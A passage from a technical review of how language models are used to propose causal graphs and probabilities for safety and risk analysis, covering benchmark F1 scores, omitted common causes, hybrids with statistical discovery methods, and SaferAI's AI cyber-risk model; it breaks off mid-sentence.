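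With breadth-first search, GPT-4's F1 fell from 0.93 on Asia to 0.54 on the Alzheimer's graph (0.56 in the study's full results). For comparison, the last column of the table gives the F1 of someone who knows the correct causal order and draws an arrow between every pair of variables. This F1 is calculated from the size of each graph.

| Graph | Variables | Arrows | GPT-4, breadth-first | Every possible arrow |
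|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 8 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| COVID-19, breathing | 11 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Alzheimer's | 11 | 19 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Bus delays | 11 | 10 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| COVID-19, other organs | 63 | 138 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

This is a demanding comparison, because knowing the whole order already takes a lot of knowledge. But it shows that a method can reach an F1 of about 0.5 on a dense graph without knowing which variables affect each other directly. GPT-4 was at most slightly better than this rule on the four new graphs, and it was worse on the largest one.

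Memorisation probably explains only part of the drop from Asia to the Alzheimer's graph, because the Alzheimer's graph also has more than twice as many arrows. The method of questioning has a large effect too. Srivastava and colleagues asked GPT-4 about pairs of variables in the Alzheimer's graph and got an F1 of only 0.22. Abdulaal and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the same graph and reported an error ratio of 0.27, equivalent to an F1 of 0.73. With GPT-4o-mini, Nagesh and colleagues got averages of 0.59 for pairwise questions, 0.65 for breadth-first search and 0.69 for whole graphs.

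The older graphs weren't always easier than the newer ones. In the study by Nagesh and colleagues, the whole-graph method averaged 0.66 in repeated runs on Asia and 0.30 on Child, both below its 0.69 on the newer Alzheimer's graph. Abdulaal and colleagues' results for GPT-4 are equivalent to an F1 of 0.35 on a bnlearn graph about Sangiovese grapes. A public graph can still be hard if it is large or obscure.

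### A stress test on Asia

In *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference*, Patel, Patel and colleagues (November 2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, on the Asia network alone. For each pair of variables, they asked for the probability of a direct causal link in one prompt and the probability of no direct link in another. The two probabilities often did not add up to one. When they conflicted or were nearly equal, the researchers recorded the model as uncertain.

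They then calculated F1 with different penalties for uncertain answers. With no penalty, uncertain answers are ignored, so a model that gave a definite answer for only one pair and got it right would score 1. Raising the penalty to its maximum lowered GPT-4o's score by about 0.29 and the small gpt-oss-20b's by 0.44. The scores of GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to 1.

Most of the models had higher recall than precision, meaning they drew too many arrows. Several drew an arrow directly from smoking to breathlessness, although in the reference graph smoking affects breathlessness only through lung diseases.

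The weaker models' scores also depended on how well the prompt described the variables. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.29 with variable names only and 0.84 with the richest descriptions, while GPT-4.1 went from 0.71 to 0.82. Those descriptions contained explicit hints about causes and confounding, so part of the improvement came from answers already in the prompt. An analyst who writes detailed descriptions may likewise get their own assumptions back from the model.

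GPT-5.2's near-perfect result on Asia is weak evidence about how the model would do on a new protection system, because Asia is a familiar graph that GPT-4 could already reproduce from the list of variables.

### Extra arrows and missing arrows

In other tests on public graphs, language models also drew too many arrows. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) found that a language model working without data had very high recall but lower precision on several bnlearn graphs. The paper warns that the graphs were probably in the model's training data.

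Language models can also miss arrows that are in the expert graph. With breadth-first search on the COVID-19 breathing graph, GPT-4 found nine of the 20 arrows and added one false one (precision 0.90, recall 0.45). In their whole-graph prompt, Nagesh and colleagues told the model to include an arrow only if a clear mechanism supported it. In the run where pairwise questions produced 134 arrows for Child, this prompt produced 20, while the reference graph has 25.

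Language models tend to add arrows for indirect causes when asked about variables one pair at a time, and are prone to leave out real arrows when asked for a sparse graph. The omissions matter in safety work because a missing arrow implies independence, which usually makes a system with backups look safer than it is.

### Newer models on an unfamiliar graph

The best test of more recent models on a new graph is small. *Causal Models with Tiny Data*, by Singh, Mathur and colleagues, covers nine yes/no variables about people with dementia in rural and Indigenous communities in the United States and Canada. The variables include caregiver burden and the patient's "life-space", which measures how far and how often someone leaves home. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Thinking and GPT-5.2 five times each for weighted causal relationships. For each model, they averaged the weights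 and added arrows from the strongest down, skipping any that would close a loop.

All three models' graphs shared six arrows. The experts' graph contained five of them but reversed the sixth. The models' graphs showed a smaller life-space increasing the caregiver's burden, while the experts' graph showed the burden affecting the life-space. Singh and colleagues suggest that both may be true at different times. If so, a graph without loops can show both effects only if it has separate variables for each period.

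They also report that the models left out socio-economic factors such as sex and education, which the experts considered important causes, although one of the six shared arrows starts from the caregiver's education. Agreement among three models therefore doesn't guarantee that they have included everything an expert would.

Singh and colleagues compared the graphs with data from 20 patients and concluded that neither the experts' graph nor the models' graphs fit them. About 27% of the independence claims implied by the experts' graph conflicted with the data, as did about the same share of those implied by Claude's. When a program removed arrows to improve the fit, fewer than three arrows were left in each graph. But 20 patients are too few to detect most real effects, so we can't tell from these data whose graph is better. None of these graph tests included the strongest models of late 2026.

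### Experts who drew different graphs

A low F1 indicates a bad graph only if the reference graph is good. Abdulaal and colleagues combined the graphs of five experts using a consensus rule. According to Srivastava and colleagues, the rule kept any arrow that at least two experts had drawn. An arrow can therefore count as correct even though three experts left it out, while one that only a single expert drew counts as a mistake if a language model proposes it.

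Srivastava and colleagues report substantial disagreement among the five experts. It would be useful to score each expert against a consensus of the other four. Suppose an expert drew 19 arrows, and 12 of them were in a 19-arrow consensus. That expert's F1 would be 0.63, and a language model with the same score would match that expert. Without this comparison, we can't tell from a score such as 0.54 or 0.69 whether the model is worse than a specialist.

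The whole panel can also miss a causal link. Abdulaal and colleagues built a system that combines GPT-4 with a statistical model, and it proposed an arrow from a patient's sex to tau, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. None of the five experts had drawn this arrow, but it may well be right, because a 2022 laboratory study had found a mechanism that could cause more tau to build up in females. Including it would still have lowered the system's F1 on the benchmark.

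Human analysts often disagree outside medicine too. *Let's DAG in*, a paper on causal graphs in behavioural ecology, describes a project in which 174 research teams analysed the same two data sets. Some teams got opposite results, largely because they had included different variables in their models.

Published graphs rarely include the information a reader needs to resolve such differences. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* examined 72 causal graphs and found that 70% had no stated justification for their arrows. Expert involvement was reported for only 15%. Language models learn partly from literature of this kind, and researchers may also test them against it.

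### A high F1 with the wrong conclusion

Nagesh and colleagues tested whether a graph with a good F1 also leads to the right conclusion. In the Alzheimer's reference graph, a patient's sex affects their cognitive test score only through brain volume. They fitted each elicited graph to the same 100 simulated patients and estimated the effect of sex on the score. The estimated effect was clearly negative with the reference graph.

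Only three of the 15 elicited graphs led to the same conclusion as the expert-built graph. The whole-graph method had the best average F1, but none of its five graphs led to that conclusion. Four of them had no arrow from the variable for sex, so the estimated effect of sex was exactly zero. Breadth-first search and pairwise questions had lower average F1, but breadth-first search kept the correct route in two runs and pairwise questions kept it in one. Another pairwise graph led to a clear effect in the wrong direction.

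The whole-graph failures depended on one arrow, from sex to brain volume. Omitting it lowers recall by one nineteenth but removes the entire effect. GPT-4o-mini included the arrow in one of its 15 initial proposals, then deleted it when prompted to remove weakly justified arrows. However, this editing step raised the method's average F1.

This result comes from one route in one graph, with simulated data and a small model, so the failure rate may not apply elsewhere. But the same kind of failure can occur in other graphs, because F1 gives every arrow the same weight and a conclusion may depend on only one or two of them.

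### An omitted common cause

In the two-sensor protection system, the arrows that matter most are those from a shared cause. Without one, the probability that both sensors fail is 0.0001. Now suppose the power supply is down on 0.002 of demands, which disables both sensors, and that the sensors otherwise fail independently. Each sensor's overall failure probability is still 0.01, so its probability of failing while the power is on, q, has to satisfy

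0.002 + 0.998 × q = 0.01

which gives q = 0.00802. The probability that both sensors fail is then

0.002 + 0.998 × 0.00802² = 0.00206

or about 0.0021. Leaving out the power supply makes the system look about 20 times safer than it is. Each sensor fails just as often in both cases, so an engineer would have to test both together, and it would take about 1,450 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing one double failure.

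In a larger model, this mistake would barely lower F1. Suppose the full graph of a plant has 40 arrows, and a language model reproduces all of them except the two from the power supply to the sensors. Precision is 1, recall is 0.95 and F1 is 0.97. A graph with all 40 arrows and two false ones would have an F1 of 0.98. No entry in the probability tables can make up for the missing arrows. The false arrows mean more probabilities to elicit, but they do little harm if the tables give the extra parents no effect.

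The researchers supplied the list of variables in all of these graph tests, so even a perfect F1 would not show that a model would have thought of the power supply. Abdulaal and colleagues report one encouraging case of a model going beyond its list. While considering whether the gene APOE4 affects tau, their system suggested that another gene, TREM2, might influence both. The researchers obtained data on a protein linked to TREM2 and found that it was associated with tau, though the mechanism is unclear. One case is not enough to tell how often a model finds a missing common cause or how many false ones it suggests.

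*NoisyCausal* (Xu and Fu, 2026) tested how well language models reason about a described scenario, not whether they can recover an expert's graph. Its 10,617 questions covered scenarios that were generated from invented causal graphs and then disturbed in various ways. GPT-4 answered 62.8% correctly without disturbances and 54.0% when a hidden variable influenced several of the visible ones. When the model drew a graph before answering, these figures rose to 80.7% and 73.5%. In another comparison, accuracy fell from 65.3% with no graph to 60.9% with a randomly rewired one. The models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are old.

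Human experts miss causes too. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, a review of health research published between 1999 and 2017, found that only 37% of the available graphs included any unobserved variable. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had ten teams analyse dependent failures in the same cooling-water system of a German reactor, partly to find out how uncertain such analyses were (*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, 1987).

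*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared two hospital teams' lists of possible failures with incident reports. The teams had mapped how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, and had listed what could go wrong at each step. The lists included the kind of failure involved in 13 of the 22 relevant incidents reported over three years. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed.

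## Using a language model's graph together with data

Data can correct mistakes in an elicited graph, and the graph can supply edge directions that the data do not determine. How much the data can correct depends on how the analyst combines the two.

### Markov equivalence

Records of two variables can reveal that they are related but not, on their own, which one is the cause. As Srivastava and colleagues explain, there are two ways to write the joint distribution of X and Y:

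P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

The left side corresponds to a graph in which X causes Y, and the right side to one in which Y causes X. Without further assumptions, both graphs fit any data set equally well.

Graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences between variables. Suppose maintenance records show that the failures of two sensors are related overall, but independent once the state of their power supply is known. Three graphs imply this pattern:

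- power supply → sensor A and power supply → sensor B
- sensor A → power supply → sensor B
- sensor B → power supply → sensor A

More records of the same kind cannot separate them, but anyone who knows what a power supply does would draw both arrows leaving it.

Data can orient some arrows. If two variables are independent overall but become related once a third is held fixed, the third is their common effect, provided no hidden variable is involved. Experiments can orient other arrows. If switching off the supply disables a sensor, but disconnecting the sensor leaves the supply running, the arrow runs from the supply to the sensor.

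The PC algorithm, a standard method for learning causal graphs from data, starts with a line between every pair of variables. It removes a line if it finds that the two variables are independent given some set of the others, then orients the remaining lines where the pattern of independences allows. An expert or a language model could supply directions for the lines that stay undirected.

*LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (Kitson and Constantinou, 2026) compared three statistical programs with three small language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini) on 26 published networks. The programs used 10,000 simulated records per data set. They found 80% of the reference arrows, and the language models found 60%. The language models gave the right direction for 96% of the arrows they found, compared with 77% for the programs. Giving the programs and the language models equal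 weight produced a better graph than either alone in 22 of the 26 networks, and raised F1 by an average of 0.056 over the better of the two.

These conditions were favourable. The simulated data came from the reference graphs, and the arrows the language models found may have been the easiest to orient. Kitson and Constantinou disguised the variables' names to prevent memorisation, but Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new descriptions from files that contained the reference graph, so the descriptions may have included hints.

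### One wrong constraint

An analyst can add a language model's claim as a fixed constraint, which requires or forbids an arrow regardless of the data, or as a soft prior, which only makes some graphs more probable than others. The difference matters most when the claim is wrong, because data can outweigh a soft prior but not a fixed constraint.

Take the two sensors again. Each fails on 1% of demands, and nobody has recorded the state of the power supply. One graph has no shared cause, so both sensors fail together on 0.0001 of demands. The other has a shared supply, which raises this to 0.00206. Bayes' rule compares the graphs:

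posterior odds = prior odds × P(D | shared supply) / P(D | no shared cause)

Each demand on which both sensors fail multiplies the odds of a shared supply by about 21. A demand on which only one fails multiplies them by 0.80, and a demand on which neither fails multiplies them by 1.002.

Suppose the supply really is shared, but the language model assigns the shared-supply graph a probability of only 0.001. On average, the odds are even after about 1,500 demands, and after 10,000 the shared supply is almost certain. If the analyst instead treats the language model's answer as a fixed constraint, the prior odds of a shared supply are zero, and no amount of data can raise them. The analyst will keep using 0.0001 as the probability of a double failure even as double failures occur 20 times as often.

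A wrong constraint can also create new errors elsewhere. Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues (2025), in *From Guess2Graph*, give an example with four variables, one of which causes the other three. An expert wrongly says that this variable has no edges to the others. The PC algorithm could discover that the other three are not directly connected only by holding their common cause fixed, which the constraint prevents. Even with unlimited data, it therefore draws three false edges and misses all three real ones.

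Data can outweigh even a soft prior only when the competing graphs predict different data. If a language model's prior makes one graph nine times as probable as a Markov-equivalent one, the ratio is still nine to one after a million observational records. A language model's answers about edge direction are therefore most useful where observational data cannot correct them.

### The PC hybrid

Treating the language model's graph as a fixed constraint can still improve the average result. Srivastava and colleagues combined the PC algorithm with the graph GPT-4 produced by breadth-first search. PC had to keep every line GPT-4 proposed, and it used GPT-4's directions before orienting the remaining lines. This hybrid reached an F1 of 0.67 on the Alzheimer's graph (0.66 in the full results).

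| Graph | PC alone | GPT-4 alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, breathing | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Bus delays | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19, other organs | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The results in the table come from an independence test designed for linear relationships. With a more flexible one, the hybrid scored 0.73 on the Alzheimer's graph but only 0.50 on the bus delays. It found about 16 of the 19 arrows in the Alzheimer's graph, compared with nine for GPT-4 alone and four for PC alone. Fixing the directions of some arrows probably allowed PC to infer others.

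The hybrid keeps every false arrow that GPT-4 proposes, which lowered its precision on some graphs. The researchers also tried forbidding arrows that GPT-4 had not proposed. On the Alzheimer's graph, forbidding a random three quarters of these arrows reduced F1 from 0.62 to 0.54. On the bus delays, forbidding arrows that experts had ruled out raised F1 slightly, from 0.67 to 0.70. An analyst should therefore not treat a missing arrow in a language model's graph as a claim that the variables are independent.

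### The strength of a soft prior

Xu and Corter (2026), in *KG-SoftMAP*, add a bonus or penalty for each arrow to the usual score for how well a graph fits the data. An arrow that the language model proposes with full confidence gets a prior probability θ of 0.8, and one that it does not propose gets 0.01. The amount added to the score is ln(θ / (1 − θ)), which is +1.4 for the first value and −4.6 for the second. Leaving aside random variation and small-sample corrections, adding an arrow raises the total score if

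m × γ + ln(θ / (1 − θ)) > (k / 2) × ln m

Here m is the number of records that include all the relevant variables, γ is the strength of the dependence and k is the number of extra probabilities that the arrow requires. For two yes/no variables with no other parents, k is 1.

If the variables are unrelated, γ is zero, and the score rejects even a confidently proposed arrow after about 16 records. Missing arrows are much harder to correct. In the two-sensor example, γ is about 0.0047 because joint failures are rare. Adding an arrow between the sensors to stand in for the unrecorded supply would take about 700 demands with a neutral prior and about 1,800 if the language model had left the arrow out.

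Xu and Corter designed their method for very incomplete records. With 1,000 records and only 5% of the entries present, any two variables appeared together in two or three records on average. Methods using only data recovered almost nothing, while Xu and Corter's reached an F1 of 0.19 to 0.32. Its advantage was larger with 20% or 40% of the entries present, where it reached 0.44 to 0.97 and the best result from data alone was 0.48. However, they built the prior for these tests from the true graph, with some noise added.

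They also tested graphs elicited from a language model. With 40% of the entries present, the final F1 was 0.72 on a protein network and 0.66 on Child. The precision and recall reported for the elicited graphs imply F1 scores of about 0.68 and 0.64 without the data, so the data improved them only slightly. When the prior was a random graph with no correct arrows, the final F1 was zero.

An analyst can also let the data determine the prior's strength. Shan and Zhou (2026), in *PRCD-MAP*, do this for time series by giving each proposed arrow a trust factor τ:

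log-odds used = τ × log-odds stated

With τ = 1, a stated probability of 0.9 stays the same. With τ = 0.5 it becomes 0.75, and as τ approaches zero it approaches 0.5, which favours neither presence nor absence. The program raises τ where the data support the prior and lowers it where they conflict with it. On real air-quality and medical data, language-model priors improved the ranking of true arrows above false ones by 0.067 and 0.089, on a scale where random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On traffic data with anonymous variables, which give a language model no basis for a prior, the program lowered τ.

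Shan and Zhou prove that the expected harm from a bad prior is small, but the proof averages over many possible priors and assumes enough data to estimate the graph. With too few records, the program cannot reliably estimate how much weight to give the language model.

### Guess2Graph

Hiremath and colleagues use the language model's graph only to choose the order of the statistical tests. Order matters because PC tests each pair of variables while holding fixed various sets of their neighbours. While a false line remains, its two variables each have an extra neighbour, so PC runs more tests on their other lines. In a small sample, each extra test may remove a real line by mistake.

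The algorithm works as follows:

1. The language model proposes a graph.
2. The program lists the pairs that this graph leaves unconnected, followed by those that it connects, in random order within each group.
3. It goes through the list and removes a line whenever a test finds the pair independent.

The language model never decides whether a line stays. Of the two versions, PC-Guess keeps PC's rounds, testing every pair with no variables held fixed, then with one, then with two. gPC-Guess runs all the tests on one pair before moving to the next, so a good guess can help it remove false lines sooner.

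| Aim | What it promises | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | With unlimited data, the method recovers the correct graph, up to Markov equivalence, however bad the guess | Tests become exact as data grow; no loops; no unrecorded common causes; no dependences that cancel out |
| Improvement | A more accurate guess gives a better chance of recovering every line | Errors are independent and equally likely for real and false lines |
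| Protection in small samples | The guess does no harm on average | As for improvement, and the guess is right at least half the time |

For PC-Guess, the proofs of improvement and protection cover only a single round, because removing one edge early can make others harder to remove later. For gPC-Guess, they cover the whole edge search, but the protection is relative to gPC-Guess with random guesses, not to ordinary PC. In tests with simulated experts, gPC-Guess did best only when the experts were right at least about 70% of the time.

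The assumption that errors are equally likely is also unrealistic. On the COVID-19 breathing graph, GPT-4 found fewer than half of the real arrows but added only one false one. The assumption that there are no unrecorded common causes is a more serious problem for safety work. If the power supply isn't among the variables, the consistency guarantee does not apply, and reordering the tests can't add the missing variable.

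The experiments used samples of 100 records. On protein data with 11 variables, gPC-Guess's F1 rose by over 30 percentage points as simulated experts became more accurate, while PC-Guess improved only slightly. F1 here does not measure whether the lines point in the right direction. With guesses from Claude Opus 4.1, gPC-Guess beat the unguided methods by about 10 points. However, the protein network has been public since 2005, so Claude may have memorised it. Experts worse than chance reduced F1 by about 8%, and good guesses helped less as the samples grew.

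To keep its guarantee, Guess2Graph leaves some of the language model's most useful knowledge unused. It uses the model's guess to find lines, a task the statistical programs did better in Kitson and Constantinou's study, and it leaves lines undirected where the data cannot orient them.

### Deferring to the language model

Another approach is to use solved cases to learn when the language model is more reliable than a statistical method. Clivio, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts*, tested this on the Tübingen pairs, a public collection of paired variables with known causal directions. They trained a classifier on the training pairs where the two sources disagreed, to predict from each pair's text description which source was right.

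On the 52 test pairs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were each right about 75% of the time, and the three statistical methods were right 44 to 69% of the time. Combining a language model with a statistical method did better than the language model alone in five of six cases, with a best result of 82%. That is only three or four more correct pairs than the language model got alone, and the language models had probably seen the collection in training. Clivio and colleagues trained each classifier on only 11 to 36 disagreements. A safety analyst would need a similar set of solved cases from the field being modelled.

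### The case against a deciding role

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, argue that a language model should never help decide whether an arrow exists or which way it points. Their argument has four premises:

1. A language model predicts each word from the words before it, while a causal graph predicts each variable from its causes. Its training therefore gives it no theoretical basis for identifying causes.
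2. It processes numbers as pieces of text, so showing it the data does not solve the problem.
3. Using its unreliable judgements as constraints or priors destroys the guarantees of causal discovery algorithms.
4. Good published results come partly from prompts that contain the answers.

They conclude that a language model may guide the search for a graph, but that only statistical scores or tests should decide the result.

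The premise about word prediction does not show that language models cannot identify causes, because any joint distribution can be written as a chain of predictions in any order, and a text may state what causes what. Wu and colleagues also tested older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and found that some did worse when a sentence mentioned the effect before the cause. This is evidence that the models are unreliable, but the 96% accuracy on causal direction in Kitson and Constantinou's study is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models cannot identify causes at all.

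The premise about numbers matters little for the hybrids, because they leave the data analysis to statistical programs.

On guarantees, Wu and colleagues are right about fixed constraints, as the power-supply example shows. Their case against soft priors is weaker. They object that a score for fit to the data and a score for agreement with the language model are on different scales and cannot be added. But if both are log-probabilities, Bayes' rule adds them:

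log P(G | D) = log P(D | G) + log P(G) + constant

The data term grows with the number of records and the prior term does not, so the data can outweigh a wrong prior. The objection does apply to penalties that are not probabilities and to methods that subtract a bonus from an independence test's statistic. The adjusted statistic no longer follows the distribution that the test assumes.

The premise about prompts has some support. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 14 small public data sets and found that when the prompts contained poor background information, most of its wrong claims remained in the final graph, even though they entered only as soft priors. Unlimited data would outweigh such a prior, but with the data at hand it can still determine the result. The descriptions in Kitson and Constantinou's study may also have leaked the answers. This is less of a concern for the PC hybrid,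 because Srivastava and colleagues used graphs published after GPT-4's training data ended.

Wu and colleagues' method may not fully follow their own rule. Before the search starts, the language model removes pairs of variables that it rates as very unlikely to be causally related. Unless a later step can restore these pairs, removing them rules out any arrow between their variables.

The argument justifies banning fixed constraints from a language model where a missed arrow could be dangerous, but not banning soft priors. This is particularly true for an arrow's direction, where the alternatives are to run an experiment, ask a human expert or leave the edge undirected. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* offers a further safeguard by keeping the language model's claims open to rejection and exposing any conflict with the data.

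In *Tags for DAGs*, Busch, Willig and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise in which the language model only labels the variables, for example as "demographic" or "symptom". If most of the arrows that the data can orient run from demographic variables to symptoms, the method orients the remaining lines between demographic variables and symptoms the same way. This works only if the data orient enough arrows to reveal a pattern and the remaining lines follow it.

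### Rare hazards without data

For many rare hazards, there are no useful data to combine with the graph. Bayes' rule then returns the prior unchanged, Guess2Graph has no tests to order, and the analyst cannot learn from data how much to trust the language model.

A small data set can even mislead. In the earlier example, where two sensors share a power supply, there is an 81% chance that 100 demands will include no double failure. Suppose one sensor fails alone on two of those demands and nothing fails on the other 98. The odds of a shared supply then fall by about a fifth, even though the supply is shared.

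Some methods replace the data with more language-model judgements. *Step-by-Step Causality* (2026) uses a panel of language-model experts to judge each causal relation, and assumes that each expert is wrong less than half the time and that their errors are roughly independent. Researchers have measured correlated errors between models, which makes independence doubtful, so a majority vote would probably correct fewer mistakes than these assumptions imply.

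For a physical system, an engineer can often run a test instead. Switching off the power supply on a test bench could reveal in minutes a dependence that might not appear in thousands of recorded demands. Where no such test is possible, the graph still depends on judgement. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey of statistical tests, recommends treating a language model's claims as soft priors and keeping an auditable record of their origin.

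The analyst can also calculate the risk under several graphs instead of choosing one. Suppose the language model's graph has no shared supply, but the analyst gives a 10% probability to the graph that has one. The probability that both sensors fail is then

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.00206 = 0.0003

or about three times the figure from the language model's graph alone.

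## Reported uses in hazard analysis and AI risk models

Most reported uses of elicited numbers and graphs in safety work are trials, and the researchers usually advise checking the results further before acting on them. The most developed use is SaferAI's method for estimating how much AI adds to the risk of cyberattacks.

### How SaferAI questions its simulated experts

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps. The analyst chooses attack scenarios, breaks each one into factors and estimates those factors for attackers without AI. The analyst then picks a benchmark for each factor and asks experts how the factor would change if the attackers' AI could solve tasks of a given difficulty. Finally, a simulation combines the factors:

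expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Simulated experts can replace human experts in estimating the effect of AI. Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote their detailed profiles. One expert, the "Red Team Operator", has led simulated attacks on large companies and judges a plan by what works in practice. The prompt also tells the language model that it knows the methods of superforecasters, has been overconfident in the past and should not restrict itself to round numbers.

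In the first stage of questioning, the model analyses a benchmark task: the skills it requires, what else an AI that solved it could probably do, and what would remain out of reach. In the second, it receives this analysis with a description of the attacker, the target and one step of the attack, and must assume that the task is the hardest one the attacker's AI can reliably solve. It sets a plausible range, weighs the arguments and compares its estimate with the success rate without AI. This comparison can expose an absurd answer, but it also gives the model a number to anchor on. The model answers with a best estimate, a minimum, a maximum, its confidence in that range and a short rationale.

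To combine the answers, a program fits a distribution to each persona's estimate of each factor. It then picks a persona at random, draws a value for every factor from that persona's distributions and calculates the loss. Repeating this many times produces an equally weighted linear pool. Drawing all the factors from one persona preserves any tendency that persona has to guess high or low across factors.

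SaferAI tested the estimates for coherence and found that they rose with task difficulty and responded sensibly to stronger attackers and defences. Estimates based on two benchmarks also agreed to within 3.6 percentage points for the same AI systems. The comparisons with human panels give some evidence of agreement on probabilities, but much less on quantities.

The researchers also tested whether a human reviewer would notice false probabilities for attackers without AI. They changed three of the 12 probabilities in one scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and warned a cybersecurity expert that some values might be false. The expert objected to all three. The researchers had raised the probability of running malicious code on a victim's computers from 50% to 85%, and the expert suggested 60%. They had raised the probability of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 90%, and the expert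 said only that the estimates felt "a little high". One forewarned reviewer and three values are weak evidence, but they suggest that a reviewer may notice the direction of a large error without recovering the original number.

### Where the figures enter the risk model

SaferAI applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Murray and colleagues report that human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made these estimates for the other eight, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. The estimates fill in a Bayesian network in which arrows run from the benchmark scores to the attack steps and to quantities such as the number of attackers. The network multiplies the steps' probabilities because an attack succeeds only if every required step does.

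With the best AI of autumn 2025, the estimated loss rose in seven scenarios and fell in two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found that part of the fall came from the shape of the intervals. The ranges for attackers without AI often had a long upper tail, while Claude's were narrower and more symmetric. For quantities, the program uses a distribution whose mean is

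mean = (minimum + 4 × best estimate + maximum) / 6

Overconfidence can lower the estimated risk as well as understate its uncertainty. Suppose the damage from one attack without AI has a best estimate of $20,000 and a range of $10,000 to $400,000, which gives a mean of about $82,000. If a simulated expert raises the best estimate to $25,000 for an attack with AI but gives a range of $15,000 to $60,000, the mean falls to about $29,000. The expected loss in the model is then much lower, even though the expert thinks AI makes a typical attack more damaging.

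Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, but consider them useful for relative comparisons, such as ranking which risks to address first. These comparisons also call for caution, because the interval problem can make AI appear to reduce a risk that it increases.

The network's gates omit the usual "leak" term, the probability that an effect occurs through a cause nobody listed, so any missing route makes attacks look less likely to succeed. The model also ignores most dependence between factors. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's modellers say that representing it would require experts to estimate even more parameters, with an uncertain benefit. Jackson and colleagues reply that assuming independence is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection.

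### A stormwater network with noisy-OR gates

Kandris, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-assisted elicitation of conditional probabilities in causal networks*, did elicit leak terms. Their network describes how urban greening and stormwater controls affect runoff, infiltration and local climate. Every variable has two states, and noisy-OR gates replace the full probability tables. If pⱼ is the probability that cause j produces the effect by itself, then

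P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × Π (1 − pⱼ)

where the product covers only the causes that are present. A variable with ten yes/no causes needs 11 numbers instead of 1,024.

The saving from noisy-OR depends on each cause acting separately. Suppose heavy rain floods a street with probability 0.05, a blocked drain does so with probability 0.02, and the leak, which covers causes not in the model, is 0.01. With both causes present, noisy-OR gives a flood probability of about 0.08, but a real street might flood almost every time, because the drain matters only when it rains. Noisy-OR is also unsuitable for the two-sensor protection system, which fails only when both sensors do.

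Kandris and colleagues compared parameters from human experts, from language models alone, and from open models that could consult a curated set of evidence. They checked three things:

- whether the numbers obeyed coherence rules, including any required interactions between causes
- whether the network ranked stress scenarios in the expected order of risk
- whether repeated elicitation gave similar numbers

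The language models' parameters met the coherence rules, varied little and produced plausible rankings. When given the evidence, the open models did about as well as proprietary ones, and their answers were easier to trace. But individual parameters disagreed with the experts' values, and in some tests involving climate and deteriorating infrastructure, the errors carried through to later variables. Kandris and colleagues conclude that the models can supply a first set of parameters but that experts need to supervise them. The paper doesn't report the size of the errors, so an analyst can't tell how much correction the first set would need.

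### Drafting nuclear analyses and fault trees

In a nuclear safety trial, problems arose at an earlier stage, before anyone assigns probabilities. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote scenarios in which a steam generator tube ruptures, then drafted a human reliability analysis, which identifies the actions operators must take and assesses how they might fail. Two specialists in the method reviewed the draft. The scenarios were technically coherent and had suitable procedures and system responses, but the analysis mixed concepts from different methods and left out required steps of the task analysis. It also did not adequately identify the possible human failures, and any it missed would receive no probability, even if the model's other estimates were good.

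Engineers developing tools for this kind of analysis also warn that a language model may make up plant details, assume that a procedure contains a step it has not seen, or carry over features from another type of reactor. Supplying the right documents helps, but the model can still apply a passage at the wrong stage. The engineers propose dividing the work into small outputs in fixed formats that a person or program can inspect. This should expose many invented details. To find omissions, a reviewer also needs an independent list of what the analysis should contain.

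These problems could soon affect nuclear safety work. Guerra and Khlaaf describe nuclear providers and licensees trying to generate licensing documents with language models to speed up approval. Idaho National Laboratory is developing a system of specialised AI agents for reactor safety analysis.

According to *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025), earlier work on drafting fault trees with language models was similarly hard to assess, because experts' opinions are subjective and the importance of an error depends on the system. Common text metrics also fail to detect missing information.

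In the two-sensor example, replacing the AND gate with an OR gate would raise the calculated failure probability from 0.0001 to about 0.02, which an engineer would probably question. Omitting the shared power supply would leave the figure at 0.0001, so nothing would look wrong.

### An elicited number in a safety case

Suppose a safety case claims that this protection system fails on no more than one in 1,000 demands. The supporting evidence is the fault tree, an elicited failure probability of 0.01 for each sensor, and an argument that the sensors fail independently. Together these give a system failure probability of 0.0001 per demand, ten times better than the claim requires. If the sensors are independent, the claim holds for sensor failure probabilities up to about 0.032, so a threefold error in the elicited number would be tolerable.

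Other objections could still defeat the argument:

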